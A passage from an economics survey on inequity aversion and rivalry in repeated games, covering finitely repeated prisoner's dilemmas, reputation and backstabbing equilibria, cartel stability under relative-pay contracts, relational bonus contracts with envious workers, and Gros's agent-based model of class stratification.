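Here t is the round number. The left side is the utility of the total payoffs, and the right side is the sum of the utilities of the separate rounds. When the two are equal, past payoffs only add a constant to the player's utility in the last round. She then chooses as she would in a single round, and backward induction applies.

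Money-maximisers satisfy the condition, as do altruists who add a fixed fraction of the partner's payoff to their own and rivals who subtract such a fraction. A rival with utility x_i − λx_j has the same preferences whether she compares payoffs round by round or in total. The Fehr–Schmidt function fails the condition because its slope changes where payoffs are equal, and the Bolton–Ockenfels function fails because it is curved. The choice between rounds and totals therefore matters for players who dislike inequality in both directions, and most when the players can overtake each other.

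### The prisoner's dilemma played twice

When two players take turns exploiting each other, they also take turns being ahead. For players with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, turn-taking in the earlier example is worth −3.5 per round if they compare payoffs round by round and 5 if they compare totals, while mutual defection is worth 3. If the last round is known, the players can also be sure that the second turn will come, provided that the player who exploited first wants to let the other do the same.

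Suppose Ann and Bob both have α = 1.2 and β = 0.35, and Ann exploited Bob in the first of two rounds, so she has 10 points and he has none. The table shows what each possible second round would be worth to them if they compare total points.

| Second round | Final points (Ann, Bob) | Ann's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 16, 6 | 12.5 | −6 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects | 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
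| Ann defects, Bob cooperates | 20, 0 | 13 | −24 |
| Both defect | 13, 3 | 9.5 | −9 |

Bob defects whatever he expects Ann to do. Knowing this, Ann prefers to cooperate and let him catch up, because she values 10 points each more than a lead of 13 to 3. This requires a β of only 0.3, less than the 0.4 she would need to cooperate with a cooperator in a single round.

If both players cooperate in the first round, they start the second level, both defect because β is below 0.4, and each ends with 9. If both defect in the first round, they defect again and each ends with 6. If one exploits the other, the roles reverse in the second round and each ends with 10. A player who expects her partner to defect in the first round therefore does better by cooperating, which gives her 10 instead of 6. Repeated mutual defection is thus not an equilibrium when players compare totals, although it is the only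 equilibrium when they compare payoffs round by round. In the equilibria without randomising, one player exploits the other in the first round and is exploited in the second. The players still have to settle who goes first, and there is also an equilibrium in which both randomise in the first round.

More guilt allows more equilibria. With β = 0.5, two players who compare totals can cooperate in both rounds, for 12 points each, or take turns. They still can't defect twice in equilibrium. Even if they expected to cooperate in the second round, defecting together in the first would give each at most 9, while a player who cooperated in the first round instead would end with 10.

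### Rounds or totals

Oechssler thinks comparing totals is the natural assumption for finite games. Experimenters usually pay subjects at the end, and he asks why a player wouldn't treat payoffs from different rounds as substitutes when all that matters is what she takes home. In his view, theorists compare payoffs round by round in endless games mainly because it makes the analysis easier. The two settings also differ in a more substantive way, because a game that ends by random draw may stop before Bob gets his turn. If the game continues with probability 0.75, there is a one-in-four chance that it stops straight after Ann has exploited him, leaving him with a utility of −12. A player who compares totals has more reason to fear a single bad round when she doesn't know how many rounds are left.

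In the published version, Oechssler (2013) is more cautious. He cites evidence that subjects sometimes use narrow bracketing, making each choice in isolation instead of looking at the combined result. He concludes that only experiments can settle how to apply models of social preferences.

In some experiments, people equalise one part of a payoff instead of the total. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed*, asked subjects to divide payoffs with more than one component. In the simplest case, the components were tokens worth 1 cent and tokens worth 2 cents, which are easy to add up. Subjects sometimes equalised one kind of token instead of the money, and their decisions depended on which component the experimenters drew attention to. An earlier version of the study, Exley and Kessler (2020), covers more than 3,300 subjects. In the token experiment, equalising one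 kind of token was 63% to 83% as common as equalising total payoffs.

Both habits are therefore common, and a model that assumes only one of them will describe many people wrongly. But the components in these experiments were parts of one allocation rather than successive rounds with a partner who can respond. Players may find rounds easier to add up, because someone who has just lost 10 points has good reason to remember it, or harder, because each round ends with its own result on the screen. Experiments in which subjects alternate between favourable and unfavourable roles provide more direct evidence.

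Many experimenters pay for one randomly drawn round instead of all of them. This makes inequity-averse players treat each round separately only if they compare final payments rather than expected payments. Suppose again that Ann and Bob each exploit the other once. The draw will leave one of them with 10 points and the other with nothing. If a player with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5 compares final payments, her utility is equally likely to be 5 or −12, which averages −3.5. If she compares expected payments, both players expect 5 points and her utility is 5. These are the same per-round values as under the two kinds of comparison. Paying for one random round therefore restores the standard result only for players who compare final payments.

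Andreoni, Naecker and colleagues (2020) found that the same people can hold both views. Their subjects most often chose the option with fair chances before the outcome was drawn, then switched to the option with fair results afterwards. In a repeated game with one paid round, the draw comes after all the choices, so subjects would be judging fairness by chances. If the finding carries over, paying for one random round does not solve Oechssler's problem.

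### Strangers and the one-shot game

Experimenters who want many observations of a one-shot game often have subjects play it repeatedly with a new partner each time. The standard justification is that nobody can punish or reward a person they will never meet again. This rules out revenge and reputation as motives, but a subject who compares her total earnings with those of everyone in the room still has reason to take earlier rounds into account.

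Oechssler shows this with a two-round dictator game for four people. Two dictators each face one recipient in the first round and swap recipients for the second. Each dictator can keep all 100 in the first round and give all 100 to the other recipient in the second, so that everyone finishes with 100. If players have Fehr–Schmidt preferences over the totals of all four people, this is an equilibrium when β is at least 3/4. Equal splits in both rounds are not an equilibrium when β is below 9/11 (about 0.82). Every β falls into at least one of these ranges, so equal splits in both rounds are never the only equilibrium.

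The larger comparison group accounts for part of this. A dictator who compares herself only with her recipient splits equally when her β is above 0.6. If she compares herself with all three others and expects the second dictator to split equally, she needs a β of 9/11 even in a single round, because only one of the three is the recipient she would leave with nothing. The first equilibrium, however, depends entirely on players adding up payoffs across rounds. An experimenter who looked at each round separately would see two people act completely selfishly and then completely generously, and would misread them both times. How often this happens depends on whether subjects know how strangers in other pairs fared. In many experiments they never learn this and would have to guess.

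### When one player hides her type

The other way to sustain cooperation in a finite game is to make players unsure of each other's preferences. In a 2015 paper on signalling, Duffy and Muñoz-García analyse a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which players compare payoffs round by round. Suppose everybody knows that Bob has α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, so he wants to cooperate with a cooperator. Ann is either a fair type with the same preferences or an unconcerned type with β = 0, which is below the cutoff of 0.4. Only Ann knows her type, and Bob thinks she is fair with probability q.

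Duffy and Muñoz-García prove that this game has no separating equilibrium, in which Ann's first move would reveal her type because the fair Ann would cooperate and the unconcerned Ann would defect. If Bob cooperates in round one, the unconcerned Ann does better by copying the fair type. Defecting gets her 10 but reveals her type, so she gets 3 in round two, for a total of 13. Cooperating gets her 6 and leads Bob to take her for the fair type, so she can exploit him in round two for 10, for a total of 16.

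Suppose instead that Bob defects in round one. To show that she is fair, the fair Ann must let him exploit her in that round, which gives her −12. She then earns 6 instead of 3 in the second round, for a total of −6, whereas defecting twice would give her 6. The sacrifice might be worthwhile if the reward for mutual cooperation were larger and Ann were less envious. But the unconcerned Ann would then make it too, because she gains even more in the second round by exploiting the trust she has won. This step relies on the assumption that unconcerned people are no more envious than fair ones. Duffy and Muñoz-García support this assumption with a study of a representative Dutch sample, in which people with strong guilt also showed strong envy.

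The remaining equilibrium is a pooling equilibrium, in which both types of Ann act alike in the first round by cooperating. Bob cooperates too. He learns nothing about Ann's type, so he cooperates again in the second round if he was confident enough at the start that she was fair. The fair Ann then cooperates as well, but the unconcerned Ann defects, which Duffy and Muñoz-García call "backstabbing". This equilibrium passes the usual check, which rules out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs about a player who makes an unexpected move.

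In the last round Bob faces the same choice as in a single round with a stranger, so he must again be about 94% sure that his partner will cooperate, which here means that she is fair:

$$q \;\geq\; \frac{P - S'}{(P - S') + (R - T')} \;=\; \frac{15}{15 + 1} \;=\; \frac{15}{16}$$

He learned nothing from the first round, so it can't have made him more confident. If he starts out less sure than that, he defects, and both types of Ann defect from the beginning. More guilt would lower the confidence he needs, because exploiting a fair partner would be worth less to him. With β = 0.8, he needs to be 79% sure. With less envy, at α = β = 0.5, he needs to be 89% sure.

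The confidence Bob needs also depends on the order of moves. If he moves first in each round and Ann sees his move, he needs a confidence of only 5/6. Both types of Ann answer a last-round defection with defection, so he can no longer exploit a fair Ann and has less reason to defect. If his β is above 0.7, however, he prefers getting 3 from mutual defection to exploiting her, so moving first gives him more reason to defect. If Ann moves first, Bob needs no confidence at all, and even an unconcerned Ann cooperates in both rounds, as in the one-shot game with a fair second mover.

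An unconcerned Ann must also be patient enough to wait until the second round to defect. If she discounts that round by δ, she cooperates in the first round when 6 + 10δ is at least 10 + 3δ, which gives δ ≥ 4/7. A money-maximiser has the same critical discount factor in the endless game, because in both games the choice is between defecting now and defecting one round later.

Both players can be better off if Bob doesn't know that Ann is unconcerned, but only when cooperation pays well and Bob's envy is mild. If he knew, both would defect twice and he would get 6. If he doesn't know, he gets 6 from mutual cooperation in the first round and the sucker's utility in the second, when Ann defects. He prefers not knowing when his α is at most (R + S − 2P)/(T − S). In the running example this limit is zero, so Bob does worse by not knowing if he feels any envy. At α = 1.2, he ends with −6. If mutual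 cooperation pays 9 instead of 6, the limit rises to 0.3, and a mildly envious Bob gains from not knowing.

### Imitating a reciprocator

Duffy and Muñoz-García built on an older explanation of early cooperation that doesn't require players to dislike inequality. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) suppose that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. A selfish player then has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If she departed from it, she would reveal that she is an ordinary money-maximiser, and by backward induction both would then defect to the end.

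The doubt can be small if the game is long. In the running example, suppose a selfish player's partner thinks there is a 10% chance that she plays tit-for-tat. Kreps and colleagues' formula implies that she imitates tit-for-tat with certainty whenever at least 89 rounds remain. The number of rounds in which anybody defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game is. They note that their bounds are loose, so cooperation can last much closer to the end. It is even enough for one player to be unsure whether the other knows that she is selfish, rather than unsure whether the other plays tit-for-tat.

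They also consider players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. Each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers to cooperate when met with cooperation, as a player with enough guilt does. Cooperation until near the end is then an equilibrium, but not the only one. This equilibrium requires both players to be unsure. If everybody knows that one player prefers to defect whatever the other does, the other cannot earn her trust and both defect throughout. Duffy and Muñoz-García need only one player to be unsure, because they assume that this player is known to be fair.

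The two theories differ most in their predictions for the last round. In the backstabbing equilibrium, the uninformed player cooperates to the end. In Kreps and colleagues' first model, only a true tit-for-tat player would cooperate in the last round. Andreoni and Miller tested Kreps and colleagues' theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor. Duffy and Muñoz-García report that 86% of subjects in that experiment cooperated in the first of ten rounds, more than half did so until round six, and almost nobody did in round ten. They cite the late collapse as support for the backstabbing equilibrium. The timing fits, but cooperation fell further than that equilibrium predicts, since at least the uninformed half of the players should still have been cooperating in round ten.

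Other experiments give more support to the idea that some people really like to cooperate. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) summarises the literature as showing that cooperation falls over a finite game without reaching zero. In the paper's own model, each player wants to cooperate if the probability of meeting a cooperator is above her private threshold. For the Fehr–Schmidt player with α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 15/16. The model also allows for people who cooperate whatever they expect the other player to do. No Fehr–Schmidt player with α and β of zero or more does that in a single round, because cooperating with a known defector gives her fewer points and more envy than defecting would.

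They then vary how a fixed total stake is divided between two rounds. When the first round's stakes are small, a player risks little by trusting a stranger. But a selfish player also gives up little by cooperating to gain trust and then betraying it when more is at stake, so the best division isn't obvious. In the model, moving stakes to the second round increases cooperation in the first, but also increases betrayals after a cooperative start. In the experiment, subjects earned most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first.

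### Beliefs, kindness and the size of the stakes

All these reputations work only if the partner rewards cooperation with cooperation. An altruist may not. In Hashidate's model, where utility is a player's own payoff plus a fraction a of her partner's, an altruist who expects cooperation with probability q cooperates in a single round of the running example when

$$a \;\geq\; \frac{3 + q}{7 - q}$$

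The value of a above which a player cooperates is 0.43 if her partner is certain to defect and 0.67 if her partner is certain to cooperate. Someone with a = 0.5 therefore cooperates with a partner she expects to defect, because handing over 10 points does a lot of good. She defects on a partner she expects to cooperate, so building a reputation for cooperation with her before the last round would be a mistake.

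The effect reverses where fear exceeds greed, as in Hashidate's example with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2 and altruism spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Either everybody cooperates there or nobody does, whichever the players expect. Since altruists satisfy Oechssler's linearity condition, earlier rounds can't change what they want from the last one. But earlier rounds can still change what the players expect from each other, and therefore whether they cooperate in this example.

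Players' confidence in those expectations also affects whether they cooperate. Suppose an inequity-averse player needs to be 94% sure that her partner will cooperate before she does so herself. If her best estimate is 95% but she lowers it by two points to be safe, she defects. Hashidate proposes testing the prediction that, among subjects with the same measured preferences and the same stated belief about their partners, those who are surer of that belief will cooperate more.

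In *Fairness in Repeated Games*, Rabin (1997) shows how players can cooperate in the last round without hidden types. His players care about intentions, and want to help people who are kind to them and hurt people who are mean. These motives matter most when little money is at stake, because the gain from defecting is then too small to outweigh the wish to repay kindness. If each round is worth very little, cooperation in every round of a finite prisoner's dilemma can therefore be an equilibrium, however large the total stakes. In a single small game, the same motives can support outcomes that leave a player with less than her minmax payoff, but no such outcome can recur in every round once the overall payoffs are large enough.

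Rabin's account and the Fehr–Schmidt model therefore make different predictions about the effect of stakes. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, only the ratios between payoffs matter, so dividing every payoff in the running example by a hundred leaves the cutoff for β at 0.4 and the confidence Bob needs at 15/16. In Rabin's account, smaller payoffs in each round make it easier for players to cooperate to the end. An experiment could test which prediction is right by spreading the same money over more rounds.

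## Theory applied to cartels and to employment relationships

Cartels and jobs usually have no known last round, so the theory of infinitely repeated games applies to both. In a cartel, firms agree to keep prices high, and each is tempted to undercut the others. In many jobs, a firm promises a bonus for good work and is tempted not to pay it. Courts won't enforce a cartel agreement because it is illegal, and they can't enforce the bonus if nobody can prove how good the work was. Both agreements therefore last only as long as the parties value their future dealings.

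### Two firms that share a monopoly profit

Suppose two firms make the same product at the same constant unit cost, and all buyers go to the cheaper one. The firms agree to charge the monopoly price and split the monopoly profit M. A firm that charges slightly less gets almost all of M for one round, and its rival gets nothing. From then on, both charge a price equal to cost and earn nothing. If the managers care only about their own firm's profit, they keep to the agreement when δ is at least 1/2.

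Now let each manager subtract λ times the rival's profit from her own firm's. Sharing the market is worth (1 − λ)M/2 to her in each round, undercutting is worth M once, and the price war is worth zero. She keeps to the agreement when

$$\frac{(1-\lambda)M/2}{1-\delta} \geq M, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \geq \frac{1+\lambda}{2}$$

The critical discount factor is 0.75 at λ = 0.5 and reaches 1 at λ = 1.

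A manager who feels guilt at being ahead values undercutting at only (1 − β)M, because it puts her firm M ahead. Sharing the market equally is still worth M/2, so her condition is

$$\delta \geq \frac{1-2\beta}{2(1-\beta)}$$

This gives 0.33 at β = 0.25 and zero at β = 0.5, where the managers no longer need any threat. Santos-Pinto (2007), in *Reciprocity, Inequity Aversion, and Oligopolistic Competition*, finds the same limit in the one-shot game. With n firms, prices above cost can be an equilibrium only if every manager's β is at least 1 − 1/n. This minimum rises from 1/2 for two firms to 2/3 for three because each firm's share of the profit shrinks while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

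Envy matters only if the firms divide the market unequally. A manager whose firm has a share s below one half values the agreement at [s − α(1 − 2s)]M, the same expression as for a responder in the ultimatum game. With α = 1.2, she won't accept a share below about 35%, however patient she is. With a share of 40% and no guilt, she keeps to the agreement only if δ is at least 0.84, compared with 0.60 for a manager who cares only about profit.

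### Paying managers for relative profit

Managers may care about relative profit because of their contracts rather than their temperament. If a manager's pay rises with her own firm's profit and falls with the rival's, her contract sets λ. Lundgren's patent document, *Method and apparatus for preventing oligopoly collusion*, proposes such contracts as a remedy for cartels. When pay depends only on relative profits, λ is 1 and, as in the prisoner's dilemma, the managers have nothing to gain from cooperating.

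With a smaller λ, collusion becomes harder but not impossible. Matsumura and Matsushima (2012), in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, find that more weight on relative performance destabilises collusion. How much it does so depends on whether firms set prices or quantities. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, study two firms that choose quantities, where the market price is 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. If both managers have the same λ, the critical discount factor in their model works out as

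$$\delta = \frac{(3-\lambda)^2}{17-14\lambda+\lambda^2}$$

| Weight on the rival's profit (λ) | Critical δ, price competition | Critical δ, quantity competition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Relative pay has two opposite effects on a cartel when firms choose quantities. It makes cheating more attractive, because cheating also hurts the rival. But it also makes managers compete harder after the cartel breaks down, so they have more to lose from cheating. At λ = 0, each firm earns 0.125 in the cartel and 0.111 after it collapses. At λ = 0.5, profits after the collapse fall to 0.08. Under price competition, profits after the collapse are already zero, so relative pay can't make the punishment worse, and only the first effect remains.

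Guigou and de Lamirande's main result is that, for a given average λ, collusion is easier the more the two managers' contracts differ. This assumes that the firms divide the market so that both managers are equally tempted to cheat, which gives the more rivalrous manager a larger share. When both managers put a weight of 0.45 on relative profit, the critical discount factor is 0.60. When the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.58, although the total weight is higher, and the firm with the more rivalrous manager gets 63% of the market.

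Contracts differ in practice. Guigou and de Lamirande cite work by Angelis and Grinstein on 494 large American firms, of which 34% tied managers' pay to performance relative to other firms. Those firms based an average of 49% of performance pay on the comparison, but the share ranged from 10% to 100%.

Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, studied actual cartels and found that members were more likely than other firms to use relative pay, and more likely to drop it in the year after an outside intervention broke up their cartel. This is the opposite of what we might expect if relative pay makes cartels fragile. The researchers argue that relative pay tempts managers to sabotage rivals, which is costly, and that a cartel restrains the sabotage. Consistent with this, relative pay was associated with higher advertising spending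 only among firms outside cartels.

These findings show that firms can collude even with the amount of relative pay they actually use. This fits the table, where patient managers can sustain a cartel at every λ below 1. The findings don't refute Lundgren's argument about how pay affects cartels, because they are about how cartels affect pay.

### Inequity-averse and reciprocal managers

Santos-Pinto also gives managers Fehr–Schmidt preferences and lets them choose quantities once. Instead of a single equilibrium, there is a whole range in which both firms produce the same amount. A manager who produces more than her rival gets ahead and feels guilt, and one who produces less falls behind and feels envy, so each prefers to match the other. With the same demand as before, each firm's output q can be anything in the range

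$$\frac{1-\beta}{3-2\beta} \;\leq\; q \;\leq\; \frac{1+\alpha}{3+2\alpha}$$

If neither manager cares about relative payoffs, the only equilibrium is q = 1/3. With α = 1.2 and β = 0.5, q can be as low as 0.25, which is half the monopoly output, or as high as 0.41, which is closer than 1/3 to the competitive output of 0.5. Guilt therefore makes a cartel-like outcome possible without repetition, and envy makes a price war possible. This result depends on the kink in the Fehr–Schmidt function. Bolton and Ockenfels found that their smooth function does not change the outcome of this game when the firms are identical.

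When the game is repeated, the upper end of the range gives managers a harsher threat. For example, if two purely envious managers (α = 1.2, β = 0) punish cheating by returning to an output of 1/3 each, they need a δ of at least 0.53, the same as money-maximisers. But they can also threaten to produce 0.41 each for ever, which leaves each firm with a profit of 0.075. This threat is credible because neither manager wants to cut back and fall behind the other, and it lowers the critical discount factor to 0.24. So envy can make a cartel easier to sustain when firms choose quantities, even though it has no effect on the critical discount factor in the prisoner's dilemma.

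One manager without these preferences is enough to undo the effect, because the least guilty manager sets the lower limit and the least envious sets the upper one. In a large industry, at least one manager is likely to have an α or β near zero. Santos-Pinto notes that two firms often collude in laboratory markets, while output approaches the standard prediction as the number of firms grows. This pattern fits his model, but ordinary collusion between money-maximisers would also get harder with more firms.

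Reciprocal managers care about how the rival behaves rather than who earns more. In *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity* (İriş and Santos-Pinto, 2013), each manager puts a weight on the rival's profit that rises with the rival's price. If she sees the cartel price as kind and the price-war price as unkind, the weight is positive during the cartel and negative during the price war. She then gains less from cheating on a kind rival and loses more in the price war that follows, so the critical discount factor falls.

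The effect can be large. In their example of two firms with differentiated products, where substitutability is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, selfish managers need a δ of at least 0.53 to sustain collusion. If the weight is 0.25 in the cartel and −0.25 in the price war, the required δ falls to 0.10. Most of the drop comes from the change in weight, because managers with a constant weight of 0.25 would still need 0.43. The result therefore relies on managers who take cheating personally and never forgive it.

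All of these models assume that managers compare their firm with rival firms and ignore the customers, who pay the cartel's higher prices. İriş and Santos-Pinto point out that this may matter, citing Engel's (2007) survey of experiments, which reports that subjects collude much less when they know that the buyers are people rather than a computer simulation. A manager who feels guilty towards customers has a reason not to join the cartel.

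### A bonus that no court can enforce

A relational contract is an agreement that rests only on the value of future dealings. In the simplest version, a firm pays a fixed salary, which a court can enforce, and promises a bonus for good work, which a court can't. If the firm breaks its promise, the workers leave. Let π be the firm's profit per worker in each round and r the interest rate per round, so that δ = 1/(1 + r). The future profit from a worker is worth π/r, so the firm pays a bonus b only if b ≤ π/r.

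Envy between workers affects both sides of this condition. Suppose a firm has two workers. Each succeeds with probability 0.8 if she works hard and 0.3 if she doesn't, and hard work costs her the equivalent of 10. Without envy, a bonus for success must be at least 10/0.5 = 20 to make the effort worthwhile. Now let each worker have α = 1.25 towards the other. If she fails while her colleague succeeds, she misses the bonus and also suffers a loss of 1.25b from being behind. Hard work makes this less likely, so it gains her

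$$0.5\,b + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1.25\,b = b$$

A bonus of 10 is now enough. But even a hard-working employee has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of failing while a colleague succeeds. The expected loss from envy is 2 per round, and the firm has to make up for it with a higher salary, or the workers won't take the job.

If the firm would make 6 per worker without envy, it makes 4 with envy. Its promise is credible at interest rates up to 6/20, or 30%, when workers are not envious, and up to 4/10, or 40%, when they are. Below 30% the firm would rather have workers without envy, but between 30% and 40% it can motivate only envious ones. Kragl and Schmid also conclude in *The Impact of Envy on Relational Employment Contracts* (2009) that, for some interest rates, a relational contract is possible only with envious workers.

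Envy can also destroy the firm's credibility. If the firm would make only 3 per worker without envy, it makes 1 with envy, and the highest interest rate at which its promise is credible falls from 15% to 10%. In this example, envy helps only when the profit per worker without envy is above 4, which is the probability that a hard-working employee fails, 0.2, times the bonus needed without envy, 20. The size of α doesn't affect this threshold. Whether envy helps depends on how reliably effort leads to success, because envy is a cheap motivator only if hard-working employees rarely suffer from it.

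### Group bonuses and tournaments

A firm can avoid envy by giving both workers the same bonus. *Group versus Individual Performance Pay in Relational Employment Contracts* (Kragl, 2015) compares this with individual bonuses. A group bonus motivates each worker less, since her reward also depends on her colleague. If the firm in the example pays only when both workers succeed, hard work raises a worker's chance of a bonus by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the bonus must be 25 to motivate her.

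| Workers and scheme | Bonus needed | Profit per worker | Highest interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No envy, individual bonus | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Envy, individual bonus | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Envy, group bonus | 25 | 6 | 24% |

When workers are envious, the group bonus is more profitable than the individual bonus at interest rates up to 24%. Between 24% and 40%, only the individual bonus is credible. Kragl finds the same pattern in a fuller model, where firms can also combine the two. When the credibility problem is moderate, the best scheme often pays workers more if their colleague also does well. When it is severe, the best scheme may pay them more if their colleague does badly, even though this creates the inequality they dislike.

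Tournaments solve the credibility problem in another way. The firm commits to paying a fixed prize to whichever worker does better, so it can't save money by lying about performance. In *Relational Bonus Contracts versus Rank-Order Tournaments with Envious Workers*, Kragl (2016) finds that tournaments do better than bonuses when workers are selfish, but that bonuses can do better when workers are envious. In a tournament, one worker always earns less than the other, and the firm has to compensate both in advance for that risk. With individual bonuses, both workers may succeed and earn the same.

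### When hard work doesn't reduce envy

Envy helps the firm in these models because a worker can avoid falling behind by working harder. Fahn and Zanarone (2021), in *Pay Transparency Under Subjective Performance Evaluation*, drop this feature. Their firm sees effort directly and rewards it, so pay does not depend on luck. The two workers are equally productive, but one earns more because she has better job offers elsewhere, and the other envies her however hard he works.

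To keep the envious worker, the firm must pay what Fahn and Zanarone call an "envy premium". Suppose his colleague earns 9 more than the wage that would keep him if he felt no envy. If his α is 1.25, the firm has to pay him 5 above that wage. The gap is then 4, and his loss from envy, 1.25 × 4, offsets the extra pay. The premium lowers the firm's profit without lowering the bonus he needs, so the firm's promise to pay the bonus becomes less credible. The firm does best to shift some of his pay from bonus to salary. A higher salary is enforceable in court, narrows the gap and gives him more to lose if the firm dismisses him.

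The firm could prevent the comparison by keeping pay secret, but if workers can see each other's bonuses, a firm that cheats one of them loses the trust of both. The profit from the cheaper worker then helps to guarantee the more expensive worker's bonus. The published version, *Transparency in relational contracts* (Fahn and Zanarone, 2022), concludes that openness lets firms with limited credibility offer stronger incentives, though envy may erode the benefit.

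In all these models, workers compare themselves with each other, not with the employer. A worker who envies the employer has a further reason to dislike effort, because it enriches the employer. *Optimal Incentive Contracts For a Worker Who Envies His Boss* (2004) finds that such envy raises the optimal level of incentive pay and can make profit-sharing optimal. *Social Relations and Relational Incentives* (Dur and Tichem, 2012) shows that a manager who likes an employee can promise a bonus more credibly but threaten dismissal less credibly.

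### Evidence from workplaces

The available data support some of the assumptions behind these models but don't test their main prediction, that envy can make a firm's promise more credible. Workers react to each other's pay. The Strategic Management Society's *Pay transparency doesn't lower productivity* describes a field study in which employees who learned that they were underpaid compared with their peers slightly reduced their output. Those who learned that they were overpaid worked harder, at least for a while, and total productivity hardly changed. The drop in output fits envy, and the extra effort fits guilt, which Kragl and Schmid leave out.

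Unenforceable bonuses can also work for a reason unrelated to envy between colleagues. *Fairness and Contract Design* (Fehr, Klein and Schmidt, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment in which voluntary bonuses gave workers powerful incentives, and attributes this to concerns for fairness. An employer who feels guilty about keeping the bonus may pay it even if she has no future profit to protect. A firm's record of paying bonuses is therefore weak evidence that it pays because of the relational contract.

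Fahn and Zanarone offer preliminary evidence from a survey of pay transparency in American firms, which they matched with ratings of state courts. Firms are more open about pay in states with less reliable courts, which fits the idea that firms use openness to make their promises credible when the courts are of little help. This evidence doesn't test the role of envy, which in their model is the drawback of openness rather than the reason for it.

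## Population models: how comparison reduces the variety of strategies

In a large population of job-seekers or house-hunters, people can't single out rivals to punish, as members of a cartel can, but they still get in each other's way because the best jobs and houses attract the most competition. The physicist Claudius Gros has modelled such populations when people also compare how well they are doing. In his models, strong comparison splits identical agents into classes, and everyone in the lowest class ends up behaving the same way.

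### Competition for the best options

*Self induced class stratification in competitive societies of agents* (Gros, 2020) introduces its model with a story about friends who each buy wine for a tasting. Every shop sells one quality of wine and has only one bottle of each vintage, so a friend who picks the same shop as someone else has to settle for second best. At the tasting, the friends find out who got the better deal.

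In the formal version, M agents choose among N options. Agent a picks option i with probability p. Its strategy is pure if it always picks the same option and mixed if it randomises. The payoff it gets from option i is

$$E_i^a = v(q_i) \;-\; \kappa \sum_{b \neq a} p_i^b \;+\; \varepsilon\, p_i^a \log\!\left(\frac{R^a}{\bar R}\right)$$

The first term is the option's value to an agent that has it to itself. Quality q runs from 0 to 2 and v(q) = 1 − (1 − q)², so the best option, in the middle, is worth 1 and the options at the two ends are worth nothing. The second term is the penalty for crowding. An agent loses κ for every other agent that always picks the same option, and κ/2 for one that picks it half the time. Together, the two terms make up the material payoff, and Gros calls its expected value the agent's income.

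The third term compares the agent's reward, R, with the average reward in the population, R̄. Reward is Gros's name for expected utility, which averages the payoffs E over the options the agent uses. The logarithm is positive for an agent above the average and negative for one below it, and ε sets how much the comparison matters. Gros calls ε "envy", but his agents also gain from being above average, so in the terms used so far ε measures rivalry.

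The comparison term also contains the agent's own probability of picking the option, so an agent gains or loses, on average over its options, ε log(R/R̄) times the sum of its squared probabilities. That sum is 1 for a pure strategy and 0.1 for an agent that spreads its choices evenly over ten options. With ε = 0.7, an agent whose reward is half the average loses 0.49 from comparison if it always picks the same option, but only 0.05 if it spreads its choices over ten. An agent above the average gains most by always picking the same option. Comparison therefore pushes successful agents towards pure strategies and unsuccessful ones towards mixed strategies.

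The agents don't calculate a best reply. They play the game over and over, and each time they shift some probability towards the options that pay more than their own average. Gros uses a standard updating rule called replicator dynamics:

$$p_i^a(t+1) = \frac{p_i^a(t)\,E_i^a(t)}{\sum_j p_j^a(t)\,E_j^a(t)}$$

He typically adds 20 to every payoff in this formula to keep the steps small. An agent that divides its choices equally between options paying 0.8 and 0.6 picks the better one 50.2% of the time after one step. A typical run has 500,000 steps, starting from random strategies. The agents cannot copy each other and do not react to what any particular agent did earlier, so threats like grim trigger play no role.

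### From many strategies to two classes

Without comparison, agents mostly avoid each other. In a run with 100 agents, 100 options and κ = 0.3, every agent settled on a pure strategy. Two agents shared each of the best 35 options, and 30 agents had an option to themselves. Gros's formula gives incomes from about 0.58 to 0.87 in this state. The highest incomes come from the best of the options that only one agent uses, because the very best option is worth 1 but yields only 0.7 to each of the two agents who share it. Gros calls this state "forced cooperation", because the agents avoid each other only to escape the crowding cost.

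The table compares this run with two others in which agents compare rewards.

| 100 agents, κ = 0.3 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a pure strategy | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Agents with a mixed strategy | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Different strategies in use | 65 | 72 | 21 |

Weak comparison slightly increases variety, because a few agents start to randomise, each in its own way. With strong comparison, the population separates into two classes. The 20 agents in the upper class each have a pure strategy of their own, while the 80 agents in the lower class all play the same mixed strategy. Rewards, which used to span a continuous range, now take only two values, one for each class. A smaller population of 20 agents behaved in the same way. At ε = 0.5, most had pure strategies and four had different mixed ones. At ε = 0.7, seven agents were in the upper class and 13 in the lower.

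Gros explains that stable mixed strategies can earn different rewards only if they cover different sets of options. As ε rises, more agents randomise and these sets become harder to keep apart, until the strategies merge into a single mixed strategy.

The change is fairly abrupt. With 100 agents and κ = 0.3, the population always ends in forced cooperation below ε = 0.6 and in class separation above about 0.75. In between, the outcome depends on the random starting strategies. At ε = 0.65, about half of twenty runs ended in each state. Which class an agent joins also depends on chance, since the agents differ only in their starting strategies. The transition comes at a lower ε when crowding reduces payoffs more or when there are more agents per option.

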